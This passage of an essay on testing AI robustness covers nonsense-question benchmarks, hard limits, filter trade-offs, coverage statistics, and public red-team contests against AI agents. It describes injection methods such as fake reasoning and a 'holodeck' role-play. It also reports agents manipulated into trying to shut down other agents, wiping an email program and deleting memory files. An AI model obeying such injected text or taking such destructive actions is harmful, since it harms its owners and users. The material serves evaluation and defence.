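This is the number of attackers on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For example, two lists of 22 that shared four attackers would score 0.1. The scores were low, so the attackers that worked best against one defence were seldom the best against another. A defence can therefore look strong because its designers tested it with attackers suited to a different one. The result is also somewhat reassuring for defenders, since an attacker may have to start again whenever the defence changes.

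### Questions that make no sense

Stronger models might not need many of these repairs, if better general knowledge lets them recognise a silly premise without specific training. BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, tests something close to this. Its 100 questions use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. An invented example is a question about the right viscosity for an indemnity clause. Three language models judge whether each answer clearly rejects the question, raises doubts but still engages with it, or accepts it.

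Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of questions clearly rejected ranged from 2 to 91 per cent.

| Maker | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

All three makers improved, and Anthropic's models improved most. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the change to late 2025, before which every maker's models accepted nonsense at least half the time. But progress was uneven. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 48 per cent, higher than its successor. In May 2026, Gostev's project page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, added a result of 34 per cent for the chat version of GPT-5.5, below GPT-5.4's best score. Chat versions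 may be tuned differently from the versions that reason at length, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the whole GPT-5.5 family got worse.

The scores also depend on what counts as noticing. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the benchmark mixes a model's ability to detect nonsense with its willingness to refuse bluntly. The chat version of GPT-5.5 raised some doubts about another 39 questions, and if those count as detections, its score more than doubles to 73 per cent. An answer with a caveat may be enough for someone who only wants an explanation, but a shop still loses its goods if its agent calls a request odd and then gives them away.

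A bigger limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100 per cent. Nothing suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 does this, but its makers could have raised its score partly by making it refuse sensible questions too, and the benchmark wouldn't detect that. A matching set of odd but sensible questions would measure how often it refuses unnecessarily. The judges are another possible source of error, since they agreed with one another only about 80 per cent of the time and one of them was Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. Better judging probably wouldn't eliminate a gap as wide as the one between 91 and 48 per cent.

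### Bigger models and longer thinking

A model can be stronger in several ways, and they don't all help equally. Among models whose size is public, Arena found that larger ones tended to reject more nonsense. But DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scored 13 per cent, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78. ERNIE 4.5, with 300 billion, scored 4. Arena concludes that rejecting nonsense depends on specific choices in training. That fits the differences between makers and the results of the poetry experiments, in which Anthropic's models resisted far better than most others.

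Arena reports that, in most model families outside Anthropic's, models rejected fewer nonsense questions when they reasoned at length before answering. It suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they spend the extra time building an answer instead of questioning the premise.

In Go, more thinking time clearly helped, perhaps because KataGo's search tests each plan against the rules of the game. If a ring of stones is about to be captured, a deep enough search reaches the capture even if the network first judged the ring safe. A chatbot reasoning about an indemnity clause has no such check unless it looks something up or questions the premise, so longer reasoning can build further on the error. If this is right, longer reasoning should help most where an agent can test its conclusions, for instance by calculating what a sale would cost.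 The vending agent with the "Happy Hour" made this calculation only after someone asked.

More capable models can fail more often. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to poems more often than its smaller versions did, possibly because it understood them better. In two families of vision models, the larger ones were more likely to report the usual number of legs. A stronger model should do better when the failure comes from not understanding the input, but there is less reason to expect size to help when the model understands well enough and has learned the wrong response.

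### Limits outside the model

Developers can also leave the model as it is and impose hard limits on what it can do. In the simulated coffee market, for example, software could block every sale below the $4 at which the seller values a bean. The seller could then never end up with less than the $40 it started with, whatever new story a buyer invented. Retraining KataGo never produced a guarantee of this kind.

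However, the guarantee covers only the quantities that the rule limits. A minimum price would have prevented the newsroom giveaway, but it would have taken a spending limit to stop Claudius from buying a PlayStation. Neither rule would have stopped the agent that sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, unless the minimum price also applied to credit. Someone has to think of each quantity that needs a limit, but this is much easier than thinking of each story a customer might tell, because a shop has only a few ways to lose money.

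Hard limits also block some good decisions. A sandwich that cost $4 and expires tonight is worth selling for $2, but a shop with a higher fixed minimum price would have to throw it away. Similarly, the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early also kept it from passing in standoffs where that was the right move.

A rule may also stop one adversary without removing the weakness. The Go researchers' page of example games, *Iterated adversarial training*, describes an adversary that did not place its first stone until move 9. Changing one of KataGo's passing settings defeats it, but the researchers think that training with that setting in place would probably have produced a different adversary. The coffee rule is stronger because it limits the loss itself, whereas the passing rules restricted one move that could lead to a loss.

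### A second kind of sensor

A second sensor helps if it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose a guard robot has a camera and a heat sensor, and raises the alarm if either detects a person. If the camera misses a share $m_1$ of people, the heat sensor misses $m_2$, and their errors are independent, the robot misses

$$m_1m_2$$

If the two sensors falsely react to shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of passing animals, the share of animals that set off the alarm is

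$$f_1+f_2-f_1f_2$$

Suppose the robot raises an alarm when either the camera or the heat sensor reacts. If the camera misses everyone who somersaults and the heat sensor misses 5 per cent of them, the robot misses only 5 per cent. But if the camera reacts to 2 per cent of animals and the heat sensor to 3 per cent, the robot raises a false alarm for almost 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general an alarm that either sensor can trigger misses fewer people and raises more false alarms than one that relies on a single sensor.

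The assumption that the two sensors fail independently is weak, because an adversary can look for an input that defeats both at once. Against two Marines in a cardboard box, for instance, the heat sensor might add little. A third sensor that detects footsteps through the ground would be harder to fool in the same way, but it would cause more false alarms and make the robot more expensive.

Designers can instead require two sources to agree, which reverses the trade-off. A robotaxi could ignore any stop sign that isn't on its map. It would drive past Jason Carr's T-shirt, but it would also ignore a road worker's hand-held sign and a real sign that the council put up last week. Missing either of those could kill someone, whereas stopping for a T-shirt delays the car by a few seconds, so a car that obeys the T-shirt may well be safer.

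### Asking a person

Human approval stopped an Andon Labs agent from selling MacBooks for $5 each. Approval works best when the approver has different weaknesses from the model and can check things that the model can't. Seymour Cash, the AI manager in Anthropic's shop, had the same weaknesses as the model it supervised and couldn't check anything more.

Approving each order takes a person's time and attention. Someone who checks 200 orders a day at 30 seconds each spends an hour and 40 minutes on them, which could cancel much of the saving from an automated shop. Attention is harder to plan for. People counting passes overlooked a gorilla, and someone who has approved 199 sensible orders may not read the 200th closely.

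A company can save time by requiring approval only for orders above, say, $100, but customers who learn the threshold can split a large order into small ones. A hard limit on each customer's daily total would prevent this. A person can in turn approve reasonable sales that a hard limit would have blocked, such as the sale of the expiring sandwich.

### The price of caution

Filters and cautious defaults do little harm when they act only on real attacks, but attacks are usually rare, so even a small error rate can affect many more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 messages to a chatbot are attacks, and a filter catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks about 100 harmless messages to stop nine attacks. If attackers then adapt and nine of their ten attacks get through, the filter still blocks about 100 harmless messages but stops only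 one attack.

These numbers are invented as well, but Nasr and colleagues found the same trade-off in real filters. Many of the attacks that got through looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked many more ordinary messages. The filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences did.

A robotaxi's designers face the same choice when the car can't tell whether it is safe to move. If $p$ is the chance that moving would injure someone, $H$ the cost of an injury and $S$ the cost of a needless stop, the car should stop whenever

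$$pH>S$$

If an injury is 100,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the risk of injury is above one in 100,000. A traffic cone on the bonnet can easily raise the estimated risk above that. The designers could make the car ignore more pranks by raising the threshold to one in 10,000, but the car would then also keep driving in real emergencies where the risk was up to ten times the original threshold.

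Better information would avoid some of this trade-off. A remote operator who could see through the car's cameras might recognise a cone as a prank and get the car moving again without changing the threshold for everyone else. But somebody would still have to remove the cone, and the company would have to pay operators to be available whenever a group like Safe Street Rebel immobilised dozens of cars in one night.

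## Can a test cover what people will invent?

After repairing a system, a company usually tests it before deciding whether to release it. A good score supports a fairly precise conclusion about inputs like those in the test, but provides very little evidence about inputs that nobody on the testing team thought of, including many absurd ones.

### A thousand trials without a failure

If a system fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and testers pick $n$ of them independently, the chance that they see no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see none can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every failure rate that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is

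$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 trials this is about 0.3 per cent, and for 100 trials about 3 per cent.

If each of an attacker's attempts works with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts works is $1-(1-q)^k$. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent for 200 attempts and 99 per cent for 1,000. Even at 0.3 per cent, it is 95 per cent for 1,000 attempts. A system that passes all 1,000 trials of a test may therefore still be very likely to fail during its next 1,000 conversations.

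Both calculations apply only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs. If DARPA's robot had detected 1,000 walking Marines in a row, its developers could have concluded that it missed at most about 0.3 per cent of walking Marines, but they would have learned nothing about how often it missed somersaulting ones.

### Tricks that turn up only once

Testers can also estimate how much they haven't seen yet. The method comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who were trying to break German naval codes during the Second World War. They wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a key they had never met. Their estimate uses only the things that have turned up exactly once. If $f_1$ of $n$ observations are the sole example of their kind, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is about

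$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

A team might collect 500 successful tricks against a chatbot and sort them by kind. If 60 of them are each the only example of their kind, the next successful trick has about a 12 per cent chance of being of a new kind.

The estimate $f_1/n$ works because a rare kind of trick adds about as much to its average value as to the chance that the next trick is of a new kind. Let $p_i$ be the share of tricks that belong to kind $i$. The chance that exactly one of $n$ tricks is of this kind is $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so the kind adds $p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$ to the average value of $f_1/n$. The chance that the kind is absent from $n$ tricks and appears in the next is $p_i(1-p_i)^n$. For a rare kind, these two amounts are nearly equal. Across all kinds, the estimate is too high by at most $1/n$ on average.

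The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the method with a simulation of the naval codes. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1 per cent chance that the next message would use a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 per cent used a key not already seen.

The estimate is less certain with fewer observations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz. Under this guarantee, an estimate from 500 independent observations is within about 23 percentage points of the true value 95 per cent of the time. An estimate of 12 per cent, as in the example, could therefore mean a true value anywhere from zero to 35 per cent. The usual error is much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of kinds. For the 2,000 simulated messages, the guarantee allows an error of 11 points, but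 the actual error was about one point.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applies the same statistics to fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. Böhme treats each kind of behaviour as a species and borrows formulas that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_2$ kinds have turned up exactly twice, the estimated number of kinds still unseen is

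$$\hat f_0=\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If 30 kinds of trick had turned up twice in the example, about 60 kinds would remain unseen, and another 500 tricks should reveal about 38 of them. Such estimates tend to be too low.

All these figures depend on what counts as a kind of trick. A team could treat a Soviet vending machine and a Soviet cash register as two kinds, or group both under "false identity". The estimate can range from zero, if the categories are broad enough, to 100 per cent, if they are so fine that every trick is unique.

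### When the attacker learns

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each observation comes independently from the same source. People attacking a chatbot break this assumption because they read its replies and adapt. A hypothetical attacker might start with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt and gain 0.1 percentage points after every 100 attempts by learning from the refusals what nearly worked. Over 1,000 attempts, this attacker would have a 99.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt had stayed at 0.1 per cent, the figure would be 63 per cent.

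Although the simple formula understates the danger from an attacker who learns, it overstates the danger from one who only rewords the same bad idea 1,000 times. Those attempts are not independent, and if the first fails, the rest probably will too.

Many fuzzing tools adapt by altering earlier inputs that did something interesting, and software testers disagreed for a while about how much this distorts estimates of the remaining risk. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) found the estimates reasonably accurate even for such a tool, in an experiment on six programs that used 8.2 months of computing time in total. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the risk when the tool adapts, so a tester who trusted them might stop orders of magnitude too early. The 2021 paper also offers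 corrected estimates for these tools, but correcting for a crowd of people would be harder because nobody knows the rule they use to choose what to try next.

A second limit is that testers can find only the faults they are able to trigger. Böhme gives the example of a phone app that fails only when the battery runs low. A tool that can't simulate a low battery will never find the fault, however long it runs, and its estimate of the remaining risk will leave the fault out. Similarly, if a team tested a shopkeeping agent only with typed messages, its estimate would not cover a forged PDF.

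### Two public contests

One way to get more varied inputs is to pay strangers for them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran two large contests in which the public attacked AI agents in simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

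| | 2025 contest | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In one scenario from the first contest, participants had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had information that its customer was 14 years old. Every model broke its rules at least once in every type of scenario. Participants succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions when they messaged the agent directly, and in 27.1 per cent when they hid instructions in material it was reading, such as a web page or a log file.

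The second contest allowed only hidden instructions. In most scenarios the agent also had to conceal what it had done in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks of this type.

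A little over 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in each contest. The second contest used newer models and stricter conditions for success, so the similar rates don't mean that the agents had made no progress.

Many of the winning attacks were absurd. The most successful strategy in the second contest was to write fake reasoning in which the agent had already decided to comply, though a person would not mistake a stranger's writing for their own thoughts. One participant told agents that they were inside a "holodeck", the room in *Star Trek* that simulates other places, and supplied a fake control panel for it. Sixty-three nearly identical versions of this text worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

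Overall, though, the odd strategies did little better than ordinary lies. Attempts that presented the task as a simulation, game or story succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for impersonating someone in authority and 3.3 per cent for claiming an emergency. A typical attempt combined about four strategies, so many attempts are counted in more than one of these figures.

### What the contests leave uncounted

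A contest with hundreds of participants covers less of what people will invent than its size suggests. In 2026 the 50 most active people accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, and a single person wrote all 63 holodeck texts. Without that person, the contest might have missed the trick that worked in the most scenarios.

Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. But they may not have been finding new kinds of attack, because anyone with a working text could reuse it in another scenario. Against some models, successes rose more steeply after several thousand attempts, possibly because someone had found a text that could be reused this way.

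Counting kinds of attack would help, but the published categories are too broad. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to tag the attacks, grouped the tags into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced these to 27 strategies. The rarest strategy appears more than 1,000 times. Since none appears only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack uses a 28th strategy is zero, but only because the team chose the categories to fit everything it had collected. The number of original clusters that contain only one attack would be more informative.

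The low average success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 hides higher rates in some scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against the model and succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If they spread their attempts evenly, each scenario received about 324, and the success rate in those 13 was about 1.4 per cent, nearly three times the average. In each of the other 24, 324 failures would still be consistent with a success rate as high as 0.9 per cent, so a company that deployed the model in one of those settings could not conclude that it was safe.

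### Twenty researchers and some invented holidays

In both contests the organisers listed the forbidden actions in advance and gave prizes only for making an agent do something on the list. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a trial from February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of agents in any way they liked. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, memory that lasted between conversations, access to a chat server and almost complete control of their own virtual computers.

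One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and added holidays to it. On one, Ash was supposed to talk to certain users like a pirate or a film trailer. On another, called Agents' Security Test Day, it was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash refused to observe the holidays about half the time. The researcher then reworded the instructions, sometimes in response to Ash's reasons for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case, including by trying to shut down other agents.

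Another researcher asked Ash to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed further and confirmed twice, Ash wiped its own email program, which its owner had taken a long time to set up. The email itself stayed on the provider's server. An organiser drawing up a list of forbidden actions would probably not think to include wiping the email program to protect a stranger's password.

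The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused more than 14 versions of an attack that used fake system settings and a *Tom and Jerry* role-play. Several researchers failed to pass themselves off as Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account number behind the owner's name was wrong in a channel where it had already encountered the impostor. But when someone used the same false name in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt, Ash deleted its memory files on request.

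Shapira and colleagues did not aim to measure how often the agents fail, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so their results can't be turned into a failure rate or a Good-Turing estimate. They also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the advice of the agent software's developers. The trial is still good evidence that a small group with no fixed targets can find types of failure that a list would have left out. The newsroom deployment in which Claudius gave away its stock was a similar, informal test.

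### Programs that earn points for variety

Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers also use programs to generate attacks. A program rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second trick once it has a good one. The adversary that beat KataGo, for example, came to rely on capturing rings of stones. Two methods are meant to prevent this.

The first, called quality-diversity search, sorts attacks into a grid. One side of the grid might list ten topics and the other ten styles, such as flattery, legal language and nonsense verse. The program alters an existing attack, works out which of the 100 cells the new version belongs in, and keeps the new version if it works better than the attack already there. Attacks compete only within a cell, so a strong piece of flattery can't replace a weaker poem.

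The second method, curiosity-driven search, pays a bonus for novelty. A simple version of the reward is

$$r=s+\lambda d$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, $d$ measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the attack differs from the most similar earlier one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, repeating a reliable trick earns 1 point. A very different attack, with a $d$ of 0.8, earns 1.4 points if it works and 0.4 if it fails, so it is worth trying only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of working. If $\lambda$ is 2, the different attack earns 1.6 points even when it fails, so the program may end up producing an endless stream of strange inputs that do no harm.

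Both methods produce variety only in what their designers chose to measure. A program could fill all 100 cells of the grid without discovering that a false name works better in a new channel, because channel is not one of the grid's dimensions. Seeding the search with outside material, as Microsoft's researchers did with Wikipedia articles, makes the wording less predictable but does not remove this limit.

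### Football for ice cream

A fixed test can also contain absurd situations from the start. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, built such a test from a penalty shoot-out. Two teams take five shots each, and a language model reads the commentary and names the winner. The researchers then changed the rules, but no version requires anything harder than counting to five. In one version a team scores by missing the net, and in another the lowest score wins. In others the teams earn ice creams or cars instead of points, or shoot a net into a ball.

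Fourteen models answered 100 questions under the real rules and 100 under each of six altered sets. The two models designed for step-by-step reasoning got everything right. The weakest group, of seven models, averaged 93.7 per cent under the real rules and 84.6 per cent when misses scored. But the same group got 95 per cent with ice creams as prizes, because the usual way of counting still gave the right answer.

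The researchers also showed the models three solved examples before the questions, and average scores fell under every set of rules. They infer that examples can hinder the models. However, they drew these questions from the half of the earlier set that models had found hardest, which may explain some of the drop.

A reasoning model gave seven hundred correct answers in a row, which implies an error rate of at most about 0.4 per cent on such questions. That figure shouldn't be extended to other absurd inputs, because the test has explicit strange rules that the model is supposed to follow, whereas the journalists in the newsroom wanted Claudius to follow strange rules that it should have rejected. A model could get full marks on the football questions because it accepts whatever rules it reads.

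### Whether people or programs find more

People beat an automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest, but the contest counted the scenarios in which attacks succeeded, not the kinds of trick used. A better comparison would give people and programs the same targets and the same number of attempts. Judges who didn't know where each attack came from would then sort the successful ones by kind. Unlike a simple count of kinds, the Good-Turing estimate would indicate how likely each side's next success was to be of a new kind. If 12 per cent of the people's successes were one of a kind but only 2 per cent of the program's, the program would be close to running out of new kinds, even if it had found more so far.

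The cases so far suggest that the answer depends on whether a computer can recognise a failure. In Go it can, from the final score, and a program found the ring trick. The wiped mailbox would have been harder for a program to find, because someone had to notice that the agent's solution was out of proportion to the request and that the email it claimed to have deleted was still there. Böhme describes the same problem in ordinary software, where a tool may trigger a serious security fault and carry on because it has no way to recognise that the fault matters. Automated search should do well at finding cases where an agent running a shop sells something at a loss, since a program can check for that. People are more useful for finding losses that nobody has thought to define.

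### How tests go stale

A published test loses value when developers train on it, because a system can learn to resist the old attacks without resisting new ones, as the retrained KataGo did. Gray Swan tried to slow this down by keeping most of its collected attacks private. It selected 4,700 attacks from the first contest and ran them against 19 models, two of which had not taken part. A single attack was enough to make the models misbehave in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and within 10 to 100 attacks most models had failed in nearly all of them. The two models that had not taken part did no better, so the attacks were still effective when the results came out.

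The 2,679 attacks selected from the second contest worked 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro because 344 of the attacks came from people attacking that model. But even if all 344 worked again, the others succeeded about 37 per cent of the time, so Gemini 3 Pro still resists these attacks much better. Nobody in the contest had looked for weaknesses specific to Gemini 3 Pro, though, so a new contest may find attacks that succeed against it much more often.

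A strong model can also score well on the collection without facing many attacks capable of beating it, because most of the selected attacks came from the weaker models, which people had broken more often. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of those collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new contests every quarter for this reason. They also give each participating AI company the attacks that worked on its own models. This should help the company fix those models, but its later score on the same collection could reflect training on those attacks. Running the old collection and a new contest on the same models would show how quickly the old collection becomes outdated. If scores on the old attacks kept improving while new participants succeeded as often as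 before, the old score would no longer be a guide to the risk.

### What a fixed test is good for

An old test is still the best way to find out whether a known fault has come back. Software developers routinely keep a test for every bug they fix and run them all after each change. A contest can't replace these tests, because its participants may not try last year's trick. Old tests can also catch new faults that a change introduces. A saved set of standoffs would have shown immediately what KataGo's passing rule had broken.

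Fixed tests also allow fairer comparisons between models. In a contest, one model may attract more skilled attackers than another, or face them after they have practised elsewhere. Giving every model the same 2,679 attacks removes these differences. Most people will also try known attacks, since copying a holodeck text takes far less effort than inventing one. A model that resists known attacks is safer against casual attackers, even if an expert could still beat it.

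Such tests need to run each attack more than once. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time, a single run has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and five independent runs have a 97 per cent chance.
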